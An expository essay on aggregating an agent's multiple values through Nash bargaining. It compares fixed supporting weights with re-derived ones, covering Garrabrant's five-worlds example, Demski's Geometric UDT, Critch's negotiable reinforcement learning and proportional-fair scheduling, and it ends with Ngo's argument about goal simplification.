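Garrabrant gives an example with numbers. An agent wants to save the world (power 2/3) and to play video games (power 1/3). It will find itself in one of five equally likely worlds. An hour of work does twice as much to save the world in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on, while an hour of games is equally good everywhere. If the agent spends a fraction *p*ᵢ of its time working in world *i*, the gains added up over the five worlds are

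saving the world: *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅
video games: 5 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅).

The expected gains are a fifth of these totals, but this doesn't affect the choice. The product is largest if the agent plays all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and works all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5. The gains are then 12 from work and 2 from games. The formula gives weights of (2/3)/12 and (1/3)/2, a ratio of 1 to 3. With these weights, an hour of games is worth 3 and an hour of work in world *i* is worth *i*, so the agent should play in worlds 1 and 2 and work in worlds 4 and 5, while in world 3 the two are tied. Because the plan is at a corner of the frontier, weights of 1 to 2.5 would also support it, and they would make work the better choice in world 3.

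A menu maximizer waits to choose until it knows which world it is in. The worlds differ only in the scale of the saving gains, which doesn't affect its choice, so it works two thirds of the time in every world.

| World | Time spent working under the plan | Time spent working if the agent re-derives | Re-derived weights (saving to games) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 2/3 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | none | 2/3 | 1 to 2 |
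| 3 | all | 2/3 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | all | 2/3 | 1 to 4 |
| 5 | all | 2/3 | 1 to 5 |
| Total gains | 12 and 2 | 10 and 1.67 | |

Re-deriving the weights is worse for both values. The weight on saving the world falls just as fast as the agent's ability to save it rises, so the agent doesn't work more in worlds where its work achieves more. If it moved an hour of work from world 1 to world 5, and an hour of games the other way, it would play just as much in total and do four more units towards saving the world.

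But Garrabrant thinks this plan makes the agent work too much in the later worlds. The wish to save the world may extend to all five worlds equally, but he doubts that the wish to play video games does. Someone in world 5 who wants to play gets nothing from the fact that they would have played all day in world 1. He therefore splits the video game value into five, one for each world, and gives each a power of 1/15. The product is now largest when the agent works for (*i* − 1)/*i* of its time in world *i*, so it never works in world 1, works half the time in world 2, and works four fifths of the time in world 5.

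This changes the case for fixed weights. There are now six values, and the formula makes the weight on games in world *i* equal to *i* times the weight on saving the world, as in the last column of the table. So an agent with one fixed set of weights over six values can appear to change its weights from world to world to someone who counts only two values. Work and games also tie in every world, so the sum doesn't favor any plan over another. Re-deriving the weights no longer wastes anything, because extra work in world 5 is a loss for the video game value there, and no amount of play in world 1 makes up for it.

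### One decision at a time, or all at once?

The same waste can arise even when the agent knows which decisions it will face. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) considers how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. It treats the theories as parties to a Nash bargain, with the person's confidence in each theory as that theory's bargaining power.

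In their example, Jenny is equally confident in a utilitarian theory and in common-sense morality. She has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reducing the risk of human extinction or to homeless people. The table shows the value of each combination, first under the utilitarian theory and then under common-sense morality.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
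| --- | --- | --- |
| Give to extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Give to homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set the disagreement point at the lowest value that each theory assigns to any Pareto optimal option. If Jenny takes the decisions separately, she maximizes the product by tossing a fair coin for each, however much more is at stake under one theory. The two tosses are worth 0 on average under both theories. If she takes the decisions together, the disagreement point is (−10, −10), and she maximizes the product by letting the two die and giving to reducing extinction risk. This is worth 9 under both theories, which is 19 above the disagreement point, compared with 10 for the coin tosses.

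The supporting weights for the joint decision are 1 and 1, and they also give the right answer to each decision separately. Killing is better by 1 for the utilitarian theory and worse by 19 for common-sense morality. Giving to extinction risk is better by 19 for the utilitarian theory and worse by 1 for common-sense morality. When Jenny bargains over each decision separately, the weights on the utilitarian theory and common-sense morality are 19 to 1 for the killing and 1 to 19 for the donation, which cancels the difference in stakes.

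Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a problem for the Nash approach. Nobody can treat their whole life as a single decision, and no way of dividing it into smaller decisions is privileged, so they think a usable rule should give the same answers under many different divisions. Adding up the theories' values with fixed weights does this, provided the theories agree that the decisions are separable. A product maximizer could do the same by fixing the supporting weights, but it would first have to solve the large problem to find those weights exactly.

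### What would each agent do if it could rewrite itself?

Suppose an agent can rewrite itself before it learns which of Garrabrant's five worlds it is in. We use his original version, in which video games are a single value.

A menu maximizer would accept. When the offer comes, it faces one decision, and its menu consists of the policies it could install. It knows that if it stays as it is, the total gains will be 10 and 1.67. The policy with gains of 12 and 2 has a larger product, so the agent rewrites itself to follow that policy, for instance by fixing weights of 1 to 2.5. If the offer comes only after it has learned which world it is in, and it has no other decisions to prepare for, it has no reason to change, because it would work two thirds of the time either way.

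A product maximizer that chooses a whole policy in advance would be indifferent to fixing its weights, because it will follow the best policy anyway. Demski and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for agents that choose a whole policy to maximize expected utility. They say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them over time. The theorem assumes that a policy's utility depends only on the agent's behavior, not on how the agent arrives at it. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof doesn't require the agent to add up its values, so it also works for an agent that multiplies their expected gains.

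Demski and colleagues find their theorem unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust its later decisions. They argue that a realistic agent has to leave some of its thinking until it reaches a situation. Fixed weights suit such an agent better than a complete plan. To set them, it needs only an estimate of the total gain for each value. In the five worlds, a rough estimate is enough, because any weights between 1 to 2 and 1 to 3 lead to the same plan. The agent can work out the details when it knows which world it is in.

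An expected-product maximizer would refuse to fix its weights. If the gains in each world are certain once the agent knows where it is, this agent also works two thirds of the time in every world, and an observer couldn't tell it from the menu maximizer. But it scores a policy by multiplying the gains in each world and then averaging the products. Under the policy with gains of 12 and 2, every world has either no work or no games, so every product is zero. The agent rejects the policy, although it would raise both values' expected gains. It already has a fixed utility function, which isn't a weighted sum, and it wants to keep that function.

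### A job offer in California

The weights can also depend on an option that never becomes available. In Garrabrant's example of a married couple, Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. Moving there would be much better for him than either city, and about as good as Boston for Alice. Garrabrant doesn't assign utilities to the cities, but the ones in the table fit his story. The couple have equal powers and a disagreement point of (0, 0).

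| City | Alice | Bob | Product | Sum with weights 41 and 34 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 44.4 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 38.2 |
| California | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 58.6 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the couple choose Boston. But suppose they make a plan before they hear about the job. If they plan to go to California if Bob gets the job and to Boston otherwise, their expected gains are 0.6 and 0.88, with a product of 0.528. If they replace Boston with Atlanta in the plan, their expected gains are 0.68 and 0.82, with a product of 0.558. So they plan to go to Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job.

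The weights for this plan are 1/0.68 and 1/0.82, a ratio of 41 to 34. As the last column shows, these weights favor California if the offer comes and Atlanta if it doesn't. When the couple choose only between Atlanta and Boston, the formula gives weights of 2 to 3. The chance of California raises Bob's expected gain, and a larger gain means a smaller weight.

If the job falls through and the couple re-derive their weights, they switch to Boston. Garrabrant thinks they should go to Atlanta, because Bob did so well in the worlds where he got the job that he can accept a loss in this one. Garrabrant would say the same of a couple who were sure of moving to California and didn't discuss a fallback until the offer was withdrawn. They might still follow the plan they would have made if they had thought about it earlier.

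The couple violate the independence axiom, because the chance of California reverses their ranking of Atlanta and Boston. But the violation appears only when we compare the two planning problems. Within either one, a single weighted sum fits all their choices. If they fix their weights at 41 to 34, they choose as a VNM agent would from then on.

### When planning ahead makes one value worse off

The couple's plan lowers Bob's expected gain from 0.88 with re-deriving to 0.82, whereas in the five worlds planning ahead was better for both values. The contrast is sharper when the agent has no choice in one of the situations.

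Suppose that half the time the agent's only option is worth (10, 0), and the other half it can divide 10 units freely between its two values. A menu maximizer divides them equally, which gives expected gains of (7.5, 2.5) and a product of 18.75. A policy maximizer gives all 10 units to the second value whenever it has a choice, which gives expected gains of (5, 5) and a product of 25. This reduces the first value's expected gain by a third without any compensation, because the agent would have had to take (10, 0) anyway. The plan doesn't avoid any waste either, since the two expected gains add up to 10 under both policies.

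The fixed weights also don't fully determine the plan. The formula makes them equal, so every division of the 10 units gives the same weighted sum. Here a slightly higher weight on the second value would break the tie correctly, because the plan gives that value everything. But if the forced option came up only a quarter of the time, the best policy would divide the 10 units into 3.33 and 6.67, and no weights can single out that division. The agent would have to store the division itself or a rule for breaking ties.

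Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, showed that few rules avoid such effects. He studied rules that choose a point from every convex feasible set of a certain kind, and proved two theorems about when they choose:

- If a rule is Pareto optimal and linear, it must be utilitarian. Linearity means that everyone has the same expected utility whether the rule chooses before the uncertainty is resolved or afterwards.
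- If a rule is Pareto optimal, concave and independent of irrelevant alternatives, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Concavity means that choosing beforehand never lowers anyone's expected utility.

In these theorems a utilitarian rule maximizes a sum with fixed weights, and an egalitarian rule equalizes gains on fixed scales. The Nash product does neither, because its weights depend on the menu. It is Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives, so by the second theorem it can't be concave. So planning ahead must sometimes lower some value's expected gain, as it does in the examples of Bob and the forced option.

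### Who has to approve the change?

In these cases, a menu maximizer will fix its weights if it is enough that the agent as a whole prefers to, because doing so raises the product from 18.75 to 25. If no value may end up worse off than it would be under re-deriving the weights, the agent has to keep re-deriving them.

Unlike Bob, a value inside an agent can't refuse to go along with a plan. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a similar point about moral theories, calling talk of bargaining between them "only metaphorical". So the agent's designer has to decide whether to protect each value from a loss, and what to count as a loss. Both values do better under the policy worth (5, 5) than at the original disagreement point of (0, 0). The first value does worse only compared with an agent that re-derives.

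Treutlein argues that a compromise must leave every participant better off than no compromise, judged by what they believed beforehand, so he doesn't start from the weights. One method he considers rescales each player's utilities by how much they vary and then adds them up. In his example, the players get (0, 0) without a compromise, and their utilities vary equally, so rescaling favors neither. The sum is largest at (−1, 3), which leaves the first player worse off than without a compromise. Weights derived from a Nash product avoid this because the agent considers only policies under which no expected gain is negative.

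The agent can protect each value from losing by the change if it measures that value's gains from what it would get under re-deriving. With the forced option, no policy is better for both values than (7.5, 2.5), so nothing changes. Nothing changes for the couple either, because with Boston as the fallback Bob already has his highest possible expected gain, and Alice can't gain unless he loses. In the five worlds, the agent still adopts the policy with gains of 12 and 2, because re-deriving gives exactly five sixths of each of those gains, and moving the disagreement point straight towards the chosen outcome doesn't affect the choice.

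### A "fair prior"

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Abram Demski proposes a similar fallback for an AI that is unsure what it should value. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that was best in expectation before it observed anything. Demski's AI considers it equally likely that humans value rainbows or puppies. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The AI will find out which they value within seconds of being switched on.

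If each hypothesis is only about the universe in which it is true, the best policy is to find out what humans value and make it, which is worth 95 on average. But people may also care about what happens in universes that are merely possible. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". If both hypotheses are nosy, making rainbows in both universes is worth 200 when humans value rainbows and 0 when they value puppies, for an average of 100. Making what humans value in each universe is still worth only 95. An updateless AI would therefore make rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies.

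Demski's solution is to use what an updating agent would do as the disagreement point. The AI then chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the two hypotheses' gains over that point, so neither hypothesis can end up with less expected utility than an updating AI would have given it. In this example, each extra universe of rainbows means one fewer of puppies, so neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, and each keeps the equivalent of one universe.

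A Pareto optimal policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the hypotheses, and Demski calls this assignment a "fair prior". The probabilities act as supporting weights, since each one multiplies a policy's utility under that hypothesis. In the example, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of about 47%, while the AI actually believes 50%. At 47% every policy ties, while at 50% rainbows everywhere is best. An AI that adopts a fair prior acts as a VNM agent. Demski contrasts this with Garrabrant's approach, which rejects the VNM axioms.

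One commenter objected that if both hypotheses are nosy, it doesn't matter which universe is actual, so the AI should just make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agreed that this would be right if humans valued rainbows and puppies equally. But he is concerned with an AI that is unsure whether humans truly value rainbows or puppies. For that AI, making only rainbows could be a catastrophe that it had enough information to avoid.

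Demski also points out that if one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, they can't both gain, because whatever is good for one is bad for the other. The product can then never be positive, and the AI is indifferent between its fallback and a policy that would benefit every other hypothesis. A pair of directly opposed values would have the same effect inside a product maximizer. Demski tentatively suggests requiring Pareto optimality only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses.

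### When should the plan begin?

Re-deriving the weights can also harm everyone in a group. Gustafsson (2021) makes this objection to ex ante prioritarianism in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*. This view applies a function with diminishing returns to each person's expected well-being and adds up the results, so benefits matter more the worse off people are. If the function is the logarithm and we measure well-being from the disagreement point, this is the Nash rule with equal powers.

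Gustafsson's case works with any such function. For example, suppose a coin toss determines which pair of options is available for Alice and Bob. On heads, the options are (10, 10) and (16, 6). On tails, they are (10, 10) and (6, 16). Either way, the equal option has the larger product, 100 against 96, so someone who decides after the toss gives each person 10. But a plan to take the unequal option in both cases would give each of them an expected 11. Allowing lotteries reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. After heads, a 5/12 chance of the unequal option maximizes the product of their expected amounts. With the same chance after tails, each person can expect about 10.4 before the toss.

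The natural remedy is for a product maximizer to evaluate whole plans from before the toss, as a policy maximizer does. It then chooses the plan worth (11, 11), with weights of 1 to 1. Gustafsson objects that any choice of starting point is arbitrary. The first point in a diagram of the decision depends on how far back someone chose to draw it. Starting from each agent's first choice fails if Alice decides after heads and Bob decides after tails, because both would then start after the toss and choose (10, 10). Starting from the beginning of time gives everyone the same starting point, but some people might never have existed, and it isn't clear that they had any expected well-being at that time.

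An updateless agent can partly avoid these difficulties. The last two arise because several people are involved, whereas a single agent can start from the moment when it chooses its policy. If it can also rewrite itself, it can make sure it carries the policy out. But the choice of that moment still matters. Suppose the agent in Garrabrant's five worlds plans only after ruling out worlds 1 and 2. Its best plan is then to work all the time in world 5 and eleven twelfths of the time in world 4, and to play all the time in world 3. Its weights are 1 to 4. So in world 3 the agent works full time if it planned at the start, two thirds of the time if it decides on arrival, and not at all if it planned in between. Garrabrant's advice to follow the plan one would have made earlier favors working full time, but it leaves open how much earlier.

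## When would it keep re-deriving its weights?

An agent has good reason to fix its weights if it can foresee its menus, judges all its values by the same beliefs, and can make its later self follow the plan. If any of these conditions fails, the weights may have to change. But the agent may have chosen a rule at the start for how they will change, in which case it is still carrying out its original plan rather than solving the Nash problem again.

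### Options the agent didn't foresee

In Garrabrant's example, an agent gives saving the world 2/3 of the bargaining power and video games 1/3. It fixes their weights at 1 and 3 respectively for five kinds of world. Suppose it expects to pass through a long series of worlds with the five kinds equally common, but every later world is of the fifth kind. In that kind, an hour of work adds 5 to the weighted sum and an hour of games adds 3, so with fixed weights the agent never plays again. If it re-derived the weights, it would spend a third of its time on games.

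The argument for planning ahead doesn't support the fixed weights here, because it covers only situations with a positive probability. If the agent assigned zero probability to an endless run of fifth-kind worlds, its choices in such a run couldn't affect its expected gains, so maximizing the product gave it no reason to plan one response over another. The weights of 1 to 3 reflected a trade in which games got less time in worlds where work achieves a lot in exchange for all the time in worlds where work achieves little, but none of the latter worlds occurred.

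Now suppose the agent had given this possibility a probability of 1/2. Overall, a world is then of the fifth kind with probability 0.6 and of each other kind with probability 0.1. The product is largest if the agent works all the time in the fifth kind, a sixth of the time in the fourth, and never in the others.

| Probability that all later worlds are of the fifth kind | Weights (saving to games) | Time for games if they are | Time for games if the kinds are mixed |
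| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 3 | none | 40% |
| 1/2 | 1 to 4 | none | 77% |
| 9/10 | 1 to 5 | 28% | 86% |

At a probability of 1/2, the plan still gives games no time in a run of fifth-kind worlds, but in return it gives them 77% of the time if the kinds are mixed. An agent that re-derived its weights during the run would go back on that trade. At 9/10, the plan itself keeps some time for games. So an agent with a complete prior over menus (a probability for every sequence of menus it might face) wouldn't have this reason to re-derive its weights.

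A bounded agent has no such prior. Twenty worlds of five kinds can form about 95 trillion sequences, and if early choices affect later menus, their order matters as well as how often each kind comes up. The agent also can't list kinds of option it has never thought of. It can reserve some probability for "something else", but it can't calculate gains from options it can't describe. In the comments on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, an online essay about what minds might grow into, its author is unsure whether even a powerful AI could anticipate enough of its discoveries to keep them from destabilizing its goals.

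Another commenter on the essay describes an engineer designing a vase. To combine weight, cost, strength and other qualities into one sum, the engineer has to guess the right trade-offs before seeing which vases are possible. The commenter thinks people find out which trade-offs they want by comparing finished designs. In this case the agent is surprised by its own preferences, and so by its powers, rather than by its options. An agent that knows it is unsure of its powers can plan for this, for instance by trying several designs before fixing any weights.

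Unforeseen options lead to real renegotiation of the weights. The agent can decide beforehand to solve the Nash problem again whenever something falls outside its plan, but it can't know what weights will result.

### Parties with different beliefs

The people an agent acts for may disagree about what will happen. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proved that the weights in a Pareto optimal policy then shift towards whoever predicted the agent's observations better. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develop the same result.

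In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the color, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot splits the cake, they get 20 each. If it gives Alice all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

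A robot with fixed weights can't do this. If Alice's utility has weight *r* and Bob's has 1 − *r*, giving Alice everything scores 30*r*, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − *r*). When *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever its color. Above 2/3 Alice always gets all of it, and below 1/3 Bob does. At exactly 2/3, the robot could use the color to break the tie between splitting the cake and giving Alice all of it, but Bob could then expect 20 at most. At exactly 1/3, Alice could likewise expect 20 at most.

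Critch's rule is to choose, after each observation *o*, the action that maximizes

*w*₁*P*₁(*o*) × (Alice's expected utility) + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*) × (Bob's expected utility),

where *P*₁(*o*) and *P*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to that observation, and each expected utility uses that person's own beliefs. After several observations, the probabilities are those of the whole record, given what the agent did.

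A Pareto optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. We can split this sum up by observation, just as a single agent can split its sum up by situation. If the parties agree about the probabilities, the probability of each observation multiplies both terms equally and doesn't affect the choice. If they disagree, each party's term is multiplied by a different probability, which acts as part of that party's weight.

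Suppose the weights start out equal, and the agent observes something that the first party gave a probability of 0.8 and the second gave 0.2. The new weights are 1 × 0.8 and 1 × 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. A second observation with the same probabilities makes the ratio 16 to 1, and a third with the probabilities reversed brings it back to 4 to 1. In the cake example, the favored person gets the whole cake at a ratio of 4 to 1, because that scores 0.8 × 30 = 24 and splitting scores 20. If the first observation's probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.4, the robot would still split the cake after it.

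Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated grid world. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails with probability 0.2. The agent set out towards goal 2. In a world where moves always succeeded, each success multiplied the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 1/0.8. After eight successes in a row, the ratio had grown by a factor of about 6, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover.

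The weights change in these cases, but nobody renegotiates them. The starting weights and the two sets of beliefs determine in advance how any observation will change them. Critch shows that the agent is in effect maximizing a single expected utility, as if a hidden coin toss had decided both whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. The current weights are the agent's probabilities for the result of that toss. He adds that to a person who made decisions this way, a shift in the weights might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

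Whether the agent should respect this kind of agreement is debatable. Whatever the color of the cake, total utility is 30 with the bet and 40 with splitting, so the bet lowers the expected total under any single set of beliefs. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because their beliefs conflict, which makes their unanimity less persuasive.

The problem rarely arises among the values of one agent, because the agent's parts can usually just pool their evidence. When the parties share beliefs, Critch's weights never change, and his result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum. The theorem assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Critch points out that if Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't, she might accept a lower weight in exchange for his information.

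Differences in patience can also change the weights according to a fixed rule. Suppose one value discounts gains by 10% a year and another by 20%. If their weights are equal today, a plan made today weights gains ten years from now by (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2 to 1, in favor of the more patient value. An agent that resets the weights to equal every year would abandon this plan. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that the reward can't depend on the current state alone if the agent is to combine such values consistently.

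Spending can also shift influence. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* gives the example of an economy, where someone who cares a lot about an event may spend money preparing for it and then have less influence if it doesn't happen. As with the couple's chance of a job in California, the possibility of one outcome changes what the group does in another. But this shift follows from choices people made beforehand and doesn't require a new bargain.

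### Decisions the agent can't bind itself to

The losing side of a bet has a reason to back out. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob is due to get nothing. If he can then insist on a new bargain, giving Alice the whole cake yields a product of 0 and splitting it yields 400, so a product maximizer splits it. If Alice can do the same after a green cake, they get 20 each whatever the color, and both lose the extra 7 they expected from the bet. Critch and Russell say that such contracts may help negotiations succeed, provided the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets have been settled.

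Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing party could still expect at each step, by running 100 simulations under that party's beliefs. The losing party, which wanted goal 2, expected a good result until the agent turned away, and then its estimate fell sharply. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Unless an agent can rewrite itself to rule out a new bargain in advance, it has to allow for what its later self will want.

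The disagreement point may also move for an agent without this power. What the agent has already secured becomes the fallback for its next decision, so the order of its decisions can change the result. Suppose an agent with two equally powerful values expects two grants. With only the first grant, it can reach any gains *x* and *y* for the two values that satisfy *x* + 2*y* ≤ 8. With only the second, the limit is 2*x* + *y* ≤ 8, and with both it is *x* + *y* ≤ 10.

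| Order | After the first decision | Final outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both grants together | – | (5, 5) |
| First grant, then second | (4, 2) | (6, 4) |
| Second grant, then first | (2, 4) | (4, 6) |

After the first grant, the product is largest at (4, 2). If that point becomes the fallback, the second grant leaves 4 more units to share, and the product of the new gains is largest when each value gets 2 units. The outcome differs across the three rows even though the final menu is the same.

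In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), Kalai identified the rules that avoid this. His step-by-step negotiation condition requires the same result whether the full problem is solved directly or a smaller problem is solved first and its outcome used as the fallback. Combined with other axioms, this condition leaves only the proportional solutions, which increase all parties' gains in a fixed ratio until they reach the frontier. With a 1 to 1 ratio, either grant alone leads to (2.67, 2.67), and both grants lead to (5, 5) in either order.

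But a proportional solution, unlike the product, needs a common unit for the values. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a divide within bargaining theory. In the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, utilities are numbers with no meaning of their own, while in the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

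A weaker version of Kalai's condition still excludes the Nash product. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* combines such a version with several classical axioms, including a weak form of Pareto optimality, and finds that only two solutions remain, the egalitarian one and a utilitarian one in which nobody may fall below the disagreement point.

A product maximizer whose fallback moves therefore re-derives its weights. In the second row of the table, the weights are 1 to 2 for the first decision and 1 to 1 for the second. If the grants had arrived in the other order, the weights would have been 2 to 1 and then 1 to 1. The agent could avoid this by keeping the original fallback for every decision and planning for both grants together, but it would again have to foresee the grants and stick to its plan.

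### Weights from running totals

An agent doesn't need a complete prior if it records what each value has gained so far. Mobile networks use a rule of this kind, called proportional-fair scheduling. *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions* (Kushner and Whiting, 2002) analyzes it for a base station that sends data to one user at a time, while the rate each user could receive keeps changing. The station divides the rate each user could receive now by the average rate that user has received so far, and serves the user with the highest ratio. If it always served the user with the highest current rate, users with poor signals would get almost nothing.

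Suppose two users have averaged 400 and 100 units per slot, and could now receive 600 and 200. The ratios of current rate to past average are 1.5 and 2, so the station serves the second user, although the first could receive three times as much. The station is maximizing a weighted sum in which each weight is 1 divided by the user's average gain so far. This is the formula for the supporting weights of a Nash outcome with equal powers, applied to past gains instead of planned ones.

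The rule also increases the product of the averages as fast as possible at each step. In each slot, every average shrinks by the same small percentage, and the station adds something only to the average of the user it serves. The addition raises the logarithm of that average in proportion to the user's rate divided by the average. Serving the user with the highest ratio therefore gives the largest immediate increase in the sum of the logarithms.

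It isn't obvious that these small steps lead to the best long-run result, because the steps available depend on the averages already reached. Kushner and Whiting prove that they do, provided that the rates are bounded, vary continuously, and follow a stable pattern over time. The averages approach a single point wherever they start, and no other way of assigning the slots leads to long-run averages with an equal or larger sum of logarithms. (They add a small constant to each average, to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.)

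In one of their examples, two users have average possible rates of 572 and 128 bits per slot. With running totals, each user gets most of its slots when its own signal is unusually good, and the long-run throughputs are 429 and 96. If the station ignored the changes in rates and gave each user half the slots, they would get 286 and 64. A menu maximizer that could divide each slot would do no better, because splitting the time equally always maximizes the product within a slot.

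Stolyar (2005), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of the Gradient Scheduling Algorithm*, considers a more general problem, in which the possible service rates depend on a random state and the aim is to maximize any concave function of the long-run averages, such as the sum of their logarithms.

For the five kinds of world, the rule leads to the weights the agent would have chosen by planning. With unequal powers, each weight is the value's power divided by its average gain. If the five kinds keep coming up equally often, the average gains approach 2.4 for saving the world and 0.4 for games, and the weights approach a ratio of 1 to 3. The agent doesn't need to know the frequencies beforehand. It keeps using the same rule to update its weights as it learns.

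If the environment drifts, the result depends on how the agent weighs past gains. Suppose that after 1,000 mixed worlds, when the totals are 2,400 and 400, every world is of the fifth kind. An agent that weighs all past gains equally will work full time for the next 320 worlds, until the totals are 4,000 and 400 and the weights are 1 to 5. From then on it spends a third of its time on games. An agent that discounts past gains by 1% per world returns to games after about 28 worlds.

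Kushner and Whiting recommend discounting for a similar reason, since a few unusual values early on can distort a plain average for a long time. Their example discount of 0.01% per slot gives a memory of about ten seconds at 1,000 slots per second. Discounted averages can follow a changing environment, but they never stop fluctuating around the best point. A larger discount makes them follow changes faster and fluctuate more.

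A short memory also prevents some trades. If kinds of world come in blocks that last much longer than the agent's memory, the averages adjust to each block as if there were no others. The agent then works about two thirds of the time in every block, as a menu maximizer would.

New parties cause a different problem, because a user who joins with a recorded average of zero gets an enormous weight and takes slots even when its signal is very poor. Kushner and Whiting suggest starting newcomers at an estimate of their long-run average. An agent that acquires a new value would need a similar estimate. It could also guarantee each value a minimum to protect it during a long drift, as *Optimal Utility Based Multi-User Throughput Allocation subject to Throughput Constraints* does for network users.

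Running totals average over what has already happened, so they can't help with a decision that happens only once. If the agent will only ever see one of Garrabrant's five worlds, it has no earlier worlds to learn from. A policy maximizer instead averages over all the worlds it might see.

### The costs of re-deriving

How much an agent loses by re-deriving its weights on each menu depends on how much the menus differ. In the five worlds, both values get a sixth less than they could. In Kushner and Whiting's example, both users would get a third less. If the rates never changed, the users would lose nothing, because proportional-fair scheduling would also give each user half the slots.

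Re-deriving also gives the parties an incentive to influence the fallback. Suppose two equally powerful parties divide 10 units, and each gets 5. If the first party can secure 4 units for itself before the bargain, it ends up with 7 and the other with 3. It would want to do this even if doing so wasted 2 of the 10 units, because it would still get 6, leaving the other party with 2. The party might not need a real fallback. Critch notes that Alice has an incentive to exaggerate what she could get without an agreement, so that Bob will concede her a higher weight. She might also misreport her beliefs to make the agent's decisions seem to matter more to her.

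When each outcome becomes the fallback for the next decision, the parties also have a reason to compete over the order of decisions. In the example with two grants, each value gets 6 if its preferred grant comes first and 4 if it comes second. With running totals, a party can benefit from hiding its gains. If the agent records only half of what one party receives, that party's weight is twice what it should be, which has the same effect as doubling its power.

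A party can also benefit from being counted twice. If two parties with identical interests bargain against a third over the 10 units, and any units they win count in full for both, the product is largest when they get 6.67 units. They would get 5 if they were counted as one party. The same problem arises in *Geometric UDT* when an AI bargains between hypotheses about human values, because the result depends on how finely it divides them. Demski suggests using each hypothesis's probability as its exponent in the product, which makes the division matter less.

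Values such as health and learning have no incentive to exaggerate or hide information, but people do, and so can separate processes within an agent that each pursue one value and can affect what the others see. If the agent fixes the weights, these parties can manipulate them only when they are set, whereas re-deriving the weights gives them a new chance with every decision.

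## Would fixed weights reduce many values to one simple goal?

An agent that fixes its weights no longer has to re-derive them, but it also stops looking for a new compromise on every menu and maximizes one weighted sum. Some writers on AI worry that a mind with many values will turn into a maximizer of one simple thing as it becomes more intelligent, and fixing the weights can look like the first step in that process.

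In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) refers to his argument, from earlier in the same series of posts, that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals become more systematic, until the AIs are "squiggle-maximizers". A squiggle-maximizer tries to fill the universe with some small pattern that means nothing to people, such as a molecule of a certain shape.

Ngo starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to find and use patterns. Someone who recognizes a cat in a picture, for example, no longer has to remember every pixel. Ngo therefore expects a more intelligent AI to store everything, including its goals, in a more compressed form. He thinks the simplest goals are those an agent can evaluate by scoring many separate pieces of the world and adding up the scores, without limiting the sum to a particular region such as a room or a planet. Counting squiggles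 throughout the reachable universe is such a goal.

Ngo's human parallel is utilitarianism. Someone who values honesty, dignity and kindness may come to see them as rough guides to maximizing welfare. If they then prefer simpler definitions of welfare, they may end up counting only pleasure. The most extreme hedonists would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Ngo offers this as a reason to take the possibility seriously, not as a firm prediction.

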